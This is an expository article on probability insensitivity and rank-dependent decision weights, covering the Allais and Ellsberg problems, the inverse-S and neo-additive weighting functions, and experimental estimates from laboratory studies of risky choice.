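# Probability insensitivity and the overweighting of extreme outcomes: the experimental evidence and its limits

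## How outcomes get their weight in a choice

Probability insensitivity is the tendency to respond too little to differences in probability when choosing between options with uncertain outcomes. A person with this tendency will pay only slightly more for a lottery ticket when its chance of winning rises from 40% to 50%, but will pay a good deal for a rise from 0% to 1%. As a result, an option's best and worst outcomes count for more in the choice than their probabilities warrant, and the outcomes in between count for less. Economists and psychologists have studied the pattern since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly with small gambles for money. Unlike older theory, their formulas distinguish an outcome's probability from its decision weight, which is how much the outcome counts when a person evaluates the option.

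Researchers distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known (a fair die), from ambiguity, where some or all of them are unknown (the level of a stock index tomorrow). Theorists developed the formulas mostly for risk and then extended them to ambiguity.

### Expected utility

The benchmark is expected utility theory. An option gives outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. A utility function u turns each outcome into a number for how much the person values it, and the value of the option is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

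EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. For a person whose utility is the square root of money, a 50% chance of 100 and otherwise nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5. A sure 25 has the same utility, so 25 is the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount this person finds exactly as good. It is less than the gamble's average payout of 50, so the person is risk averse, and all of that aversion comes from the curvature of the utility function.

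In the sum, each outcome's weight is its probability, so raising the chance of a prize by one percentage point adds the same value whether the chance goes from 0 to 1%, from 50 to 51% or from 99 to 100%.

### The Allais and Ellsberg problems

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample in 1953. Suppose you can have $1 million for sure, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people take the sure million. Now suppose you can have either an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million, and you get nothing if you lose. Most people take the chance of $5 million.

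No utility function permits both choices. With u(0) = 0 and amounts in millions, taking the sure million requires u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.89·u(1), which simplifies to 0.11·u(1) > 0.10·u(5). The other choice requires 0.10·u(5) > 0.11·u(1). The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman explained the pattern by saying that a change in probability from 0.99 to 1.00 affects preferences more than a change from 0.10 to 0.11. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) had already named this the certainty effect in *Prospect Theory*, the first paper on their own theory.

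The reversal does not depend on stated probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, offered 156 money managers a choice between two options based on the change in the Dow Jones index from one day to the next. One option paid a certain $25,000. The other paid $75,000 if the index rose more than 35 points, nothing if it rose 30 to 35 points, and $25,000 otherwise. The certain $25,000 was chosen by 68% of the managers. When both options instead paid nothing unless the index rose at least 30 points, 77% chose the one that could pay $75,000. In all, 53% of the managers switched from the first option to the second, which is inconsistent with expected utility theory because the change in payoffs was the same for both options.

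Daniel Ellsberg's problem concerns ambiguity. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people prefer to draw from the known urn whether they are betting on red or on black. If choices revealed probabilities, these preferences would mean that red and black are each less likely in the unknown urn than in the known one, which is impossible because the two probabilities must add up to one in each urn. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) concluded that no meaningful probabilities can be inferred from such choices, even approximately, though the people who make them act deliberately and in an orderly way.

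Allais's subjects knew the probabilities but did not respond to them in proportion, and Ellsberg's made choices that no set of probabilities would fit. To describe either set of choices, the weight on u(x) must be something other than a probability.

### Why probability alone cannot fix the weight

An obvious repair is to keep the sum but replace each probability p with a weight w(p), where w is some curve. Psychologists tried this from 1948 onwards, but *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility* (Diecidue and Wakker, 2001) shows a problem with it. Suppose the weights within every option add up to one, so that the option's value is a weighted average. For an option with three outcomes of probability p, q and r, w(p) + w(q) + w(r) = 1. If the p and q outcomes are merged into one, w(p + q) + w(r) = 1. So w(p + q) = w(p) + w(q) for every p and q, and the only non-negative function that satisfies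 this and reaches 1 at certainty is w(p) = p, which gives expected utility again.

If the weights can add up to something other than one, the formula can violate stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every outcome level and a better chance of reaching some, and almost everybody agrees that nobody should knowingly take the dominated option. Suppose a 1% chance gets a weight of 0.05, and an option pays one of a hundred different amounts between 9 and 10, each with probability 1%. The weights add up to 5, so with utility equal to money the option is worth more than 45, while a sure 10 is worth 10. The formula ranks the gamble far above the sure 10, although the gamble never pays more than 10.

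The 1979 version of prospect theory had this defect, and Kahneman and Tversky handled it by assuming that people discard visibly dominated options before evaluating the rest. Some theorists disliked the extra assumption. Wakker (2012) notes in *Heuristic arguments for probabilistic sensitivity and rank dependence* that thirty years passed between the first attempts to transform probabilities and the economist John Quiggin's discovery of a proper way to do it.

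### Rank-dependent utility

Quiggin proposed that the weight of an outcome depends on both its probability and its rank among the option's possible outcomes. Diecidue and Wakker explain this with a pessimist who faces 30, 20 or 10, each with probability one third. She gives more than a third of her attention to the 10, say a half. She gives more than half of the rest to the 20, say a third of the total, and the remaining sixth to the 30. If the 20 becomes a 0, the 10 is no longer the worst outcome, so she gives it less attention, though neither its size nor its probability has changed.

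Rank-dependent utility turns this into arithmetic. Order the outcomes from best to worst. For each one, work out the chance of getting at least that much. Apply the weighting function w, an increasing curve with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1, to each of those chances. The decision weight of an outcome is then the difference between its own figure and the figure for the outcome just above it:

weight of xⱼ = w(p₁ + … + pⱼ) − w(p₁ + … + pⱼ₋₁)

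For the pessimist, the chances of getting at least 30, 20 and 10 are 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Her curve has w(1/3) = 1/6 and w(2/3) = 1/2, so the weights on 30, 20 and 10 are the differences 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, as before. If utility equals money, the option is worth 16.7 to her, which is less than its average payout of 20.

The weights add up to one automatically, because each difference starts where the previous one ended. Stochastic dominance also holds. To see why, rewrite the same value as a climb from the worst outcome:

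V = u(worst) + the sum, over each step up, of w(chance of getting at least that far) × (utility gained by the step)

For the pessimist this is 10 + (1/2 × 10) + (1/6 × 10) = 16.7. Shifting probability towards better outcomes raises some of the chances in this sum and lowers none, so V goes up because w is increasing.

Diecidue and Wakker also show how choices reveal the weights. Suppose a person finds two options equally good, and each has a middle outcome of 2. If the 2 becomes 3 in both options and she now prefers one of them, the middle outcome has more weight in that option, because the extra utility of 3 over 2 is the same in both.

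A decision weight measures how much an outcome counts in a choice, which can differ from how likely the person thinks it is. A person may know that an outcome has a 1% chance and still give it a weight of 10%, either because it catches her attention or because she has decided that it matters more. Diecidue and Wakker allow for both explanations, as well as for misperception of the probability, and the formula is the same in each case. The weight also depends on whether an outcome is better than the others, but not on how much better. Diecidue and Wakker concede that the size of the difference probably matters to some extent, but they defend leaving it out as a compromise, because a theory with more freedom would predict less.

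### The inverse-S curve

Everything now depends on the shape of w. Tversky and Kahneman argued from a principle they called diminishing sensitivity. Impossibility and certainty are natural boundaries, and a change in probability has less impact the farther it is from a boundary. That makes w steep near 0, steep near 1 and shallow in the middle, a shape known as the inverse S. They fitted it with a one-parameter formula,

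w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and the median estimate of γ for gains, among 25 graduate students, was 0.61 (γ = 1 would give w(p) = p). Putting numbers into the formula shows what the same ten percentage points are worth in different places:

| Rise in the chance of the best outcome | Rise in its decision weight |
|---|---|
| from 0 to 0.1 | 0.19 |
| from 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.05 |
| from 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.06 |
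| from 0.9 to 1 | 0.29 |

The curve adds weight at both ends of the ranking because the best outcome gets its weight from the steep stretch next to 0 and the worst from the steep stretch next to 1. If the worst outcome has probability p, its weight is 1 − w(1 − p). With γ = 0.61, a 1% chance of the best outcome gets a weight of 0.055 and a 1% chance of the worst gets 0.088. Middle outcomes get their weight from the shallow part, so on the pessimist's option of 30, 20 or 10 the same curve gives weights of about 0.34, 0.18 and 0.49. One curve can therefore account for the old puzzle of why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance, since a ticket offers a small chance of the best outcome and insurance protects against a small chance of the worst.

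The formula fits best between probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. Tversky and Kahneman called the function badly behaved near 0 and 1, since people may greatly overweight a very small probability or neglect it altogether. The figures for 1% chances are therefore more illustrations of the formula than measurements of how people weight such chances.

The weighting function makes the Allais choices possible but does not guarantee them. Under rank-dependent utility, the common pair of choices requires u(5)/u(1) to be greater than w(0.11)/w(0.10) and less than (1 − w(0.99) + w(0.10))/w(0.10). Under expected utility both bounds equal 1.1, so no ratio satisfies both conditions. With γ = 0.61 the bounds are about 1.05 and 1.47, which leaves a narrow range. The median utility curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted, x to the power 0.88, falls outside it, since it would make five million worth 4.1 times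 one million. However, that curve came from stakes of a few hundred dollars, and utility presumably flattens more over millions.

### A flat middle and a low curve

A weighting function can depart from the diagonal in two independent ways. Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues (2011), in *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty*, call these likelihood insensitivity and pessimism. From here on, likelihood insensitivity means that weights change too little as probability changes between impossible and certain, which flattens the middle of the curve, and pessimism means a general shift of weight towards worse outcomes, which lowers the curve.

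Ann has w(0.1) = 0.3, w(0.5) = 0.5 and w(0.9) = 0.7. Raising the chance of a prize from 10% to 90% adds only 0.4 to its weight, half of what the probabilities warrant, so she is insensitive. She is neutral at even odds, and she overweights a 10% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst equally, giving each a weight of 0.3. Bob has w(p) = p², which gives 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81. The same change adds 0.8 to the weight, in line with the probabilities, but he is a pessimist because each weight is below the probability itself. He buys insurance, and if his utility equals money, he never buys a lottery ticket priced above its average payout. Ann may buy both.

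Abdellaoui and colleagues describe the most common curve as flat in the middle and somewhat low overall. They add that insensitivity, unlike pessimism alone, should make people slow to change a decision when new information moves the probabilities, because it pulls the weights of all intermediate likelihoods towards fifty-fifty.

### Events without probabilities, and losses

Under ambiguity, outcomes get their weights in the same way, with events in place of probabilities. A function W gives each event a number between 0 and 1, and an outcome's weight is W(getting at least this much) minus W(getting more than this). In Ellsberg's problem, a person can give a weight of 0.45 to winning a bet on red from the unknown urn, 0.45 to winning a bet on black from that urn, and 0.5 to winning a bet on either colour from the known urn. The two weights of 0.45 need not add up to one because they belong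 to separate bets, and in each bet the losing outcome gets the remaining 0.55.

People are usually indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from the unknown urn. Abdellaoui and colleagues therefore assign each colour a probability of one half, based on the person's own choices, and use a separate weighting function for that urn to convert the half into a weight of 0.45. The probabilities remain ordinary, and the difference between the two urns' weighting functions accounts for all of the person's attitude to ambiguity.

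Losses need one more change. In cumulative prospect theory, as Tversky and Kahneman call their 1992 model, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point such as the status quo. The model applies the rank-dependent recipe to each side separately, with one curve w⁺ for gains and another, w⁻, for losses:

- a gain x gets w⁺(chance of x or better) − w⁺(chance of better than x)
- a loss x gets w⁻(chance of x or worse) − w⁻(chance of worse than x)

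Suppose a player rolls a die, wins the number shown if it is even and pays it if it is odd. The gain of 6 gets the weight w⁺(1/6), the gain of 4 gets w⁺(1/3) − w⁺(1/6), and the largest loss, 5, gets w⁻(1/6). Each weight multiplies a value v(x), and v is steeper for losses. In the median estimates, a loss hurts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain pleases. The median γ for the loss curve was 0.69, so it also has the inverse-S shape. When an option mixes gains and losses, the weights need not add up to one. The largest gain and the largest loss get extra weight, and the small gains and losses near zero get less.

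### The neo-additive line

Curves with powers in them are awkward to work with, and a straight line captures most of what matters. A neo-additive weighting function is

w(p) = c + s·p for p strictly between 0 and 1, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1

where c and s are not negative and c + s is at most 1. The function jumps up by c as soon as an outcome becomes possible, rises with slope s, and jumps again by 1 − s − c on reaching certainty. Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant (2003), in *Choice under Uncertainty with the Best and Worst in Mind*, coined the name, short for "non-extreme-outcome-additive".

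Put the line into the rank-dependent recipe. The best outcome, with probability p₁, gets w(p₁) = c + s·p₁. A middle outcome gets the difference between two points on the line, in which c cancels, leaving s·pⱼ. The worst outcome gets 1 − w(1 − pₙ) = 1 − c − s·(1 − pₙ), which is (1 − s − c) + s·pₙ. So every outcome has s times its probability, the best has c on top of that, and the worst has 1 − s − c on top. Multiply by the utilities and add up:

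**V = s·EU + c·u(best) + (1 − s − c)·u(worst)**

A person who weighs outcomes this way gives expected utility a weight of s and splits the remaining 1 − s between the best and worst outcomes, with c going to the best. When s = 1, the rule is the same as expected utility. When s is below 1, only the worst outcome gets extra weight if c = 0, and only the best does if c = 1 − s. When s = 0, the person is completely insensitive to probabilities, and the option's value depends only on its best and worst outcomes.

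Chateauneuf and colleagues offer another interpretation, which suits ambiguity better. In it, a person has one best estimate of the probabilities but also considers other distributions possible, each a mixture with weight s on the estimate and 1 − s on any distribution at all. She averages the lowest and highest expected utilities over that set. The result is the same V, with 1 − s now measuring her lack of confidence in the estimate.

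The line also yields two measures used by Abdellaoui and colleagues: 1 − s as an index of insensitivity and 1 − s − 2c as an index of pessimism. The pessimism index is the extra weight on the worst outcome minus the extra weight on the best. Researchers on ambiguity apply the same two calculations to matching probabilities to isolate what ambiguity adds. A matching probability is the known probability of winning a prize that a person finds exactly as good as winning the same prize if an ambiguous event happens. *Separating Curvature and Elevation* (Abdellaoui, l'Haridon and Zank, 2009) replaces the line with a family of curves that has separate parameters for curvature and elevation.

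For known probabilities, Webb and Zank (2011) point out in *Accounting for Optimism and Pessimism in Expected Utility* that if two options have the same best and worst outcomes, the two extra terms cancel and the person ranks the options by expected utility. This makes the model testable, because departures from expected utility can appear only when the best or worst outcomes differ. If only the best outcomes differ, the person compares EU + (c/s)·u(best). With c = 0.1 and s = 0.8, each additional unit of utility at the top therefore counts as an eighth of a unit of expected utility, however improbable the top outcome is.

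The model's weak spot is that it gives the best and worst outcomes extra weight however improbable they are. With those parameters and utility equal to money, a sure 20 is worth 20, but a gamble that pays 1000 with a one-in-a-million chance and 20 otherwise is worth 118. A one-in-a-billion chance would give practically the same value. Chateauneuf and colleagues allow an exception for ambiguous events, since outcomes on events that the person treats as impossible do not count as best or worst, but this exception does not cover stated probabilities. The line is best taken as a summary of how people treat moderate probabilities, and its jumps as a stand-in for a steep stretch that nobody has measured well.

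### A worked example: rank, rarity and size

Take an option that pays 1000 with probability 1%, 20 with probability 98% and nothing with probability 1%. Let utility equal money, c = 0.1 and s = 0.8.

| Outcome | Probability | Chance of at least this | w of that chance | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.892 | 0.784 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.108 |

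The value is 0.108 × 1000 + 0.784 × 20 = 123.7, more than four times the expected value of 29.6. The shorter formula gives the same result, 0.8 × 29.6 + 0.1 × 1000 + 0.1 × 0 = 123.7. Since utility equals money, 123.7 is also the certainty equivalent. The best and worst outcomes each get nearly eleven times their probability. The extra weight on the worst outcome lowers the value by about 2, because 0 is only 20 below the usual result, while the extra weight on the best outcome raises it by about 96.

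In ordinary speech, an "extreme" outcome may be the best or worst available, a rare one, or a very large one. In rank-dependent models, only an outcome's rank makes it extreme. The 1000 in the example is the best outcome, and it is also rare and large, so it helps to change these features one at a time.

If the option also offers a 1% chance of 1100, and the chance of 20 drops to 97%, the 1000 is as large and as likely as before but now ranks second. Its weight is w(0.02) − w(0.01) = 0.116 − 0.108 = 0.008, which is less than its probability and about a thirteenth of its earlier weight. The option is now worth 142.3. Adding the 1100 prize raised the value by only 18.6, whereas adding the smaller 1000 prize raised it by 105.8, starting from an option that paid 20 with probability 99% and nothing otherwise. A model that overweighted every rare outcome would have treated the two prizes much alike.

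Rarity still matters because w depends on probability. The best outcome gets more weight than its probability only if c + s·p exceeds p, which here means p below one half. At 90%, the best outcome is underweighted at 0.82, and the worst outcome, with a 10% chance, gets 0.18. For any probabilities, the best and worst outcomes together get at least their combined probability.

The size of an outcome has no effect on its weight. If the prize in the table falls from 1000 to 21, its weight is still 0.108. But the 0 is now the outcome far from the rest, and the option is worth 17.9, less than its expected value of 19.8. With the same weights, a person who would pay more than the expected value for the first gamble would refuse to buy the second at its expected value.

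## Laboratory choices with known probabilities

Experimenters cannot observe decision weights directly, so they infer them from choices. They usually offer a gamble with stated probabilities, find its certainty equivalent, and calculate the weight that would produce it.

### Certainty equivalents and the fourfold pattern

Tversky and Kahneman took their 1992 estimates from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford who had no special training in decision theory. Each student attended three one-hour sessions on different days and received a flat $25, so their choices did not affect their earnings. On a typical trial, a computer displayed a gamble, such as a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, and the student chose between it and each of seven sure amounts. The student then chose again from seven more closely spaced amounts, and the certainty equivalent was the midpoint between the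 lowest amount accepted and the highest rejected. The students evaluated 28 gambles over gains and the same 28 over losses, with probabilities from 1% to 99%. When an answer contradicted an earlier one, the computer showed the problem again, so the data are somewhat more consistent than the students' first responses.

The last column of this table puts the median estimates into the formulas, for comparison with what the median student said:

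| Gamble | Average payout | Median certainty equivalent | Certainty equivalent from the fitted curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance to win $100 | $5 | $14 | $10 |
| 95% chance to win $100 | $95 | $78 | $77 |
| 5% chance to lose $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 |
| 95% chance to lose $100 | −$95 | −$84 | −$83 |

The students valued the unlikely gain above its average payout (risk seeking) and the likely gain below it (risk aversion). For losses they did the reverse. They would have paid $8 to escape a 5% chance of losing $100, but preferred to gamble when the loss was likely. Tversky and Kahneman call this the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes. Across all the gambles, 78% of valuations were risk seeking for gains with a probability of 10% or less, compared with 10% for gains with a probability of 50% or more. For losses the figures were 20% and 87%. The whole pattern held for 22 of the 25 students.

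The median value function has the same exponent, 0.88, for losses as for gains. In the range where the weighting formula fits well, the median γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses gives these weights:

| Probability | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for gains | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Weight for losses | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

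The weights produce most of the pattern. If a student with the median value function weighted outcomes by their probabilities, a 5% chance of $100 would be worth $3.30 to her, less than the average payout of $5. A weight of 0.13 instead of 0.05 raises the value to $10. At 95%, the value function alone would lower the gamble's value only from $95 to $94, and the weight of 0.79 lowers it further to $77. The same arithmetic holds for losses with the signs reversed. A person who has a power value function and weights outcomes by their probabilities is either risk averse for gains at every probability or risk seeking for gains at every probability, depending on the function's shape.

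The gains curve crosses the diagonal at a probability of about 0.34 and the losses curve at about 0.38. Prelec points out in *The Probability Weighting Function* that a crossing point below one half further reduces the weight of uncertain outcomes relative to sure ones, which adds to risk aversion for gains and risk seeking for losses. The median student valued an even chance of winning $100 at $36 and an even chance of losing $100 at −$42, both closer to zero than the expected values of $50 and −$50.

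Individual answers were much noisier than the medians. The students valued six gambles again in a later session, and the correlation across students between the two valuations averaged only 0.55. Goyal and Miyapuram (2019), in *Feedback Influences Discriminability and Attractiveness Components of Probability Weighting in Descriptive Choice*, repeated most of the experiment with 24 university students in India. They used the same numbers in rupees, so the largest prize was worth about $6. They also found the fourfold pattern. The share of risk-seeking responses was 70% for small chances of gain, 10% for large chances of gain, 24% for small chances of loss and 75% for large chances of loss. They counted chances of up to 25% as small, so these percentages are not strictly comparable with the American ones.

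### Separating the weights from the utility

A certainty equivalent reflects both the weighting curve and the utility function, and with simple gambles the two are impossible to tell apart. Suppose a gamble pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing, and utility is a power function with exponent α. Then

certainty equivalent / x = w(p)^(1/α)

The median student valued a 50% chance of $100 at $36. If utility equals money, this implies w(0.5) = 0.36. If utility is a power function with an exponent of 0.68, w(0.5) is 0.5, as in expected utility theory, and with an exponent of 0.88 it is 0.41. More gambles of this kind can't separate the exponent from the weights, because doubling the exponent and squaring all the weights gives the same certainty equivalents.

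Gambles with two non-zero outcomes help to separate utility from probability weighting. The median student valued an even chance of $200 or $100 at $141. Expected utility with an exponent of 0.68 gives $147 for this gamble, while the fitted model, with an exponent of 0.88 and a weight of 0.42, gives $141. The combination of gambles can therefore identify both utility and weighting, provided that utility is a power function and the weighting curve has the assumed form. If either assumption is wrong, the error in one part distorts the estimate of the other. For example, Goyal and Miyapuram fitted the weighting curve directly to certainty equivalents divided by the prize, which assumes that utility equals money, so any curvature in their students' utility shows up as lower weights.

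It is possible to learn something about the curve's shape with no assumption about utility at all. Tversky and Kahneman cite two problems from earlier work by Prelec. Most people prefer a 2% chance of $20,000 to a 1% chance of $30,000. Most also prefer a 1% chance of $30,000 combined with a 32% chance of $20,000 to a 34% chance of $20,000. Under rank-dependent utility, with amounts in thousands, the two preferences mean:

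- u(20) · [w(0.02) − w(0.01)] > [u(30) − u(20)] · w(0.01)
- [u(30) − u(20)] · w(0.01) > u(20) · [w(0.34) − w(0.33)]

The right side of the first line is the left side of the second, so w(0.02) − w(0.01) is greater than w(0.34) − w(0.33), whatever the utilities are. A percentage point near zero counts for more than one near a third. Neither problem contains a sure amount, so a special liking for certainty can't explain the answers.

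George Wu and Richard Gonzalez tested this idea systematically in *Curvature of the Probability Weighting Function* (1996). They used "ladders", series of choices that differ only in a consequence common to both options, and found that the weighting curve flattens up to a probability of about 0.40 and steepens after that. Their *Common Consequence Conditions in Decision Making under Risk* (1998) sets out three ways of shifting the common consequence and the property of the curve that each one tests. Ladders show where the curve bends, but they don't by themselves give the size of any weight.

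Abdellaoui's *Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions* (2000) and Bleichrodt and Pinto's *A Parameter-Free Elicitation of the Probability Weighting Function in Medical Decision Analysis* independently built on the trade-off method. This method first measures utility in a way that probability weighting cannot distort, then uses the measured utilities to find the weights.

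The experimenter fixes a probability p, two reference outcomes R and r (R is better), and a starting outcome x₀ that is worse than both. The person then names the x₁ that makes "R with probability p, otherwise x₀" exactly as good as "r with probability p, otherwise x₁". Under rank-dependent utility this means

w(p) · [U(R) − U(r)] = [1 − w(p)] · [U(x₁) − U(x₀)]

Next the person starts from x₁ and names an x₂ in the same way. The left side of the equation and 1 − w(p) haven't changed, so the step from x₁ to x₂ is worth as much as the step from x₀ to x₁. Repeating this gives a sequence of outcomes equally spaced in utility, without anyone needing to know w(p). With six steps, the utilities of x₀ to x₆ are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1.

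Abdellaoui's second stage finds the probability at which a subject considers a gamble on x₆ (otherwise x₀) as good as a sure x₃. If that probability is 60%, then w(0.6) = 3/6. Fitting Tversky and Kahneman's formula to the weights from money gambles gives a γ of 0.60 for gains and 0.70 for losses, almost the same as the 1992 figures. This is fairly strong evidence that the original curve was not an artefact of assuming power utility.

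Bleichrodt and Pinto worried that people give more weight to the dimension they answer in. In Abdellaoui's procedure, participants answer in amounts in the first stage and in probabilities in the second, so Bleichrodt and Pinto had their participants give every answer in years of life. The participants were 51 economics undergraduates in Barcelona, who received about $30 for two interviews two weeks apart. They imagined having one of two equally likely diseases and chose between treatments that would give different numbers of remaining healthy years depending on the disease. The reference outcomes were 55 and 45 years, and x₀ was immediate death.

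To find the weight of a 10% chance, the researchers asked students for the outcome z that made "x₄ with a 10% chance, otherwise x₃" as good as "x₅ with a 10% chance, otherwise z". Switching from the first gamble to the second gains one utility step if the 10% event happens and gives up some utility if it doesn't. Someone who weights outcomes by their probabilities would give up a ninth of a step, since 0.1 × 1 = 0.9 × 1/9. The median student's weight was 0.25, which corresponds to giving up about a third of a step.

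For probabilities of 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90%, the median weights were 0.25, 0.36, 0.53, 0.67 and 0.71, assuming that utility is linear between neighbouring outcomes on the ladder. A power utility function gives slightly lower weights, from 0.22 to 0.68. In either case, raising the probability of the better outcome from 10% to 90% adds only about 0.45 to its weight. Roughly nine in ten students gave a weight above 0.10 to both a 10% chance of the better outcome and a 10% chance of the worse one.

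Bleichrodt and Pinto could not reject a linear weighting function between 10% and 90%, which is what neo-additive weighting assumes. With 49 usable participants and four slopes to compare, the test could easily have missed a moderate bend, and Wu and Gonzalez did find one with their ladders. The choices were also hypothetical, because the outcomes were life and death. Bleichrodt and Pinto discarded answers that left one treatment better under both diseases, treating them as confusion, which also makes the data look more orderly. However, in their simulations, response errors of 5% led to errors of less than 5% in the weights.

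### Differences between people

A median curve may describe nobody. In *On the Shape of the Probability Weighting Function*, Gonzalez and Wu (1999) set out to measure the curve person by person, estimating utilities and weights together without a formula for either. They had ten graduate students value 165 two-outcome gambles each. To summarise the results they used a curve with two parameters:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

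Here γ sets the curvature, with lower values making the middle of the curve flatter, and δ sets the elevation, or overall height. At a probability of 50%, the weight is δ/(1 + δ) regardless of γ. Fitting the function to the median answers gave γ = 0.44 and δ = 0.77. These values imply weights of 0.23, 0.44 and 0.67 for probabilities of 10, 50 and 90%, so the curve is flatter than Tversky and Kahneman's.

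Individual students' curvature (γ) ranged from 0.15 to 0.89 and their elevation from 0.21 to 1.51, so the weight they gave an even chance ranged from about 0.17 to 0.60. Every student had a γ below 1 and was therefore insensitive to some degree, but they differed widely in pessimism. Likelihood insensitivity seems to be more regular than pessimism, although ten people is a small sample.

In *Risk and Rationality*, Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper (2010) looked for distinct types of people instead of describing each person separately. They used three experiments, two in Switzerland and one in China, with many gambles over real gains and losses. Their finite mixture model assumes that the population contains a few types, each with its own parameters. They estimated the parameters and group sizes that make the observed answers most probable, then calculated each person's probability of belonging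 to each type. They could assign nearly everyone to one type with a probability close to one. If the types were arbitrary divisions of a continuum, many people would have had probabilities near one half.

In all three data sets, about 80% of the participants departed significantly from linear weighting. The other 20% weighted probabilities nearly linearly and behaved essentially as if they were maximising the average payout. An average curve therefore understates the majority's insensitivity and wrongly attributes some to the minority. The second error matters in a market, where a few people who calculate average payouts may set the price.

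### What larger stakes do to the curve

Economists have long suspected that these departures would shrink if the money mattered. Tversky and Kahneman replied that flat fees and real payments had given them much the same results, and they cited an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata with master's students in Beijing. In the high-payoff condition, participants earned about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even so, they valued a 5% chance of a prize at about three times its average payout. (These were selling prices, which tend to come out higher than certainty equivalents from choices.)

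Fehr-Duda, Bruhin and colleagues (2010), in *Rationality on the rise*, ran a more informative experiment, also in Beijing, with 153 students. Each student valued 56 gambles by comparing each one with a list of 20 sure amounts. Half of the gambles had outcomes between 4 and 55 yuan, and the rest had outcomes between 65 and 950 yuan, when the average participant had about 700 yuan a month to spend. The experimenters randomly picked one small-stakes and one large-stakes decision for each student and paid both for real. For the gambles over losses, students received money in advance to cover what they might lose.

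The fourfold pattern appeared at both stake levels. For gains, the students were more cautious when the stakes were high, and Fehr-Duda and colleagues asked whether the change came from utility or from the probability weights. The exponent of the value function rose by only 0.05 and the curvature of the weighting curve only from 0.32 to 0.37, but the curve's elevation fell from 1.30 to 0.98. For losses, they found no consistent effect of stakes.

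They too found two types. About 27% of the students behaved like maximisers of the average payout at both stake levels, and the remaining 73% accounted for the whole change. Putting the majority's estimates for gains into the formula gives these weights:

| Chance of the better outcome | Weight at small stakes | Weight at large stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.67 | 0.63 |

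Raising the chance of the better outcome from 10% to 90% added only 0.24 to its weight at small stakes and 0.30 at large stakes. The large stakes, equal to a month of a student's spending money, made these students less optimistic about gains and only slightly more sensitive to probability, so likelihood insensitivity persisted.

The evidence that behaviour changed is stronger than the evidence that the change came from probability weights instead of utility. The majority's estimated exponent of 0.43 implies a sharply curved value function, which the high weights at small stakes partly offset. The standard error on the change in the pooled exponent is 0.16, so a moderate change in utility could have gone undetected. But Fehr-Duda and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a more flexible value function. If they are right, the weight of an outcome depends on how much money is at stake,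 which standard rank-dependent utility does not allow.

Hypothetical payments may hide this effect. Fehr-Duda and colleagues cite experiments by Holt and Laury in which people became more risk averse as real payoffs grew, but not as hypothetical payoffs grew. Tversky and Kahneman could still be right that incentives do not change the general shape of the curve, since the fourfold pattern appears with and without them, but unpaid experiments are likely to get the curve's elevation wrong.

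Large outcomes may also strengthen the distortion itself, giving a spectacular prize more weight than its rank and probability would. Tversky and Kahneman mentioned some evidence that the curve bends more when the outcomes are far apart. In the Beijing experiment, however, the large-stakes gambles had outcomes much farther apart in money, yet the curve was a little straighter. Elston, Leuthold and Mackenzie tested the idea in three experiments whose plans they registered before collecting data. People chose between a sure amount and an uncertain option of equal average value. When the chance was 20%, they particularly favoured the uncertain option for gains and avoided it for losses, and these preferences shrank or reversed at 50% and 80%. Larger outcomes strengthened the pattern. But participants learned the probabilities from experience instead of seeing them stated, so the result may come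 from how people remember big wins and losses. The evidence that larger outcomes strengthen insensitivity to stated probabilities remains weak.

### Replications and the fragile Allais effect

Most of the experiments so far had a few dozen participants, nearly all of them students. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk*, gave the choice problems from the 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currencies and amounts. The original results replicated for 94% of the items, though often with smaller majorities than in 1979. This shows that the direction of the choices holds across countries and languages, but not that any particular curve does, because each problem records only which of two options more people prefer, and the payoffs were hypothetical, as in 1979.

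In *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters*, Imai, Nunnari and colleagues collected 812 estimates from 166 papers. On average, the estimates fit diminishing sensitivity to both outcomes and probabilities. But they vary widely between studies, partly with the task people used to state their valuations, and much of the variation is unexplained. A single figure such as 0.61 is therefore best treated as typical of one kind of experiment.

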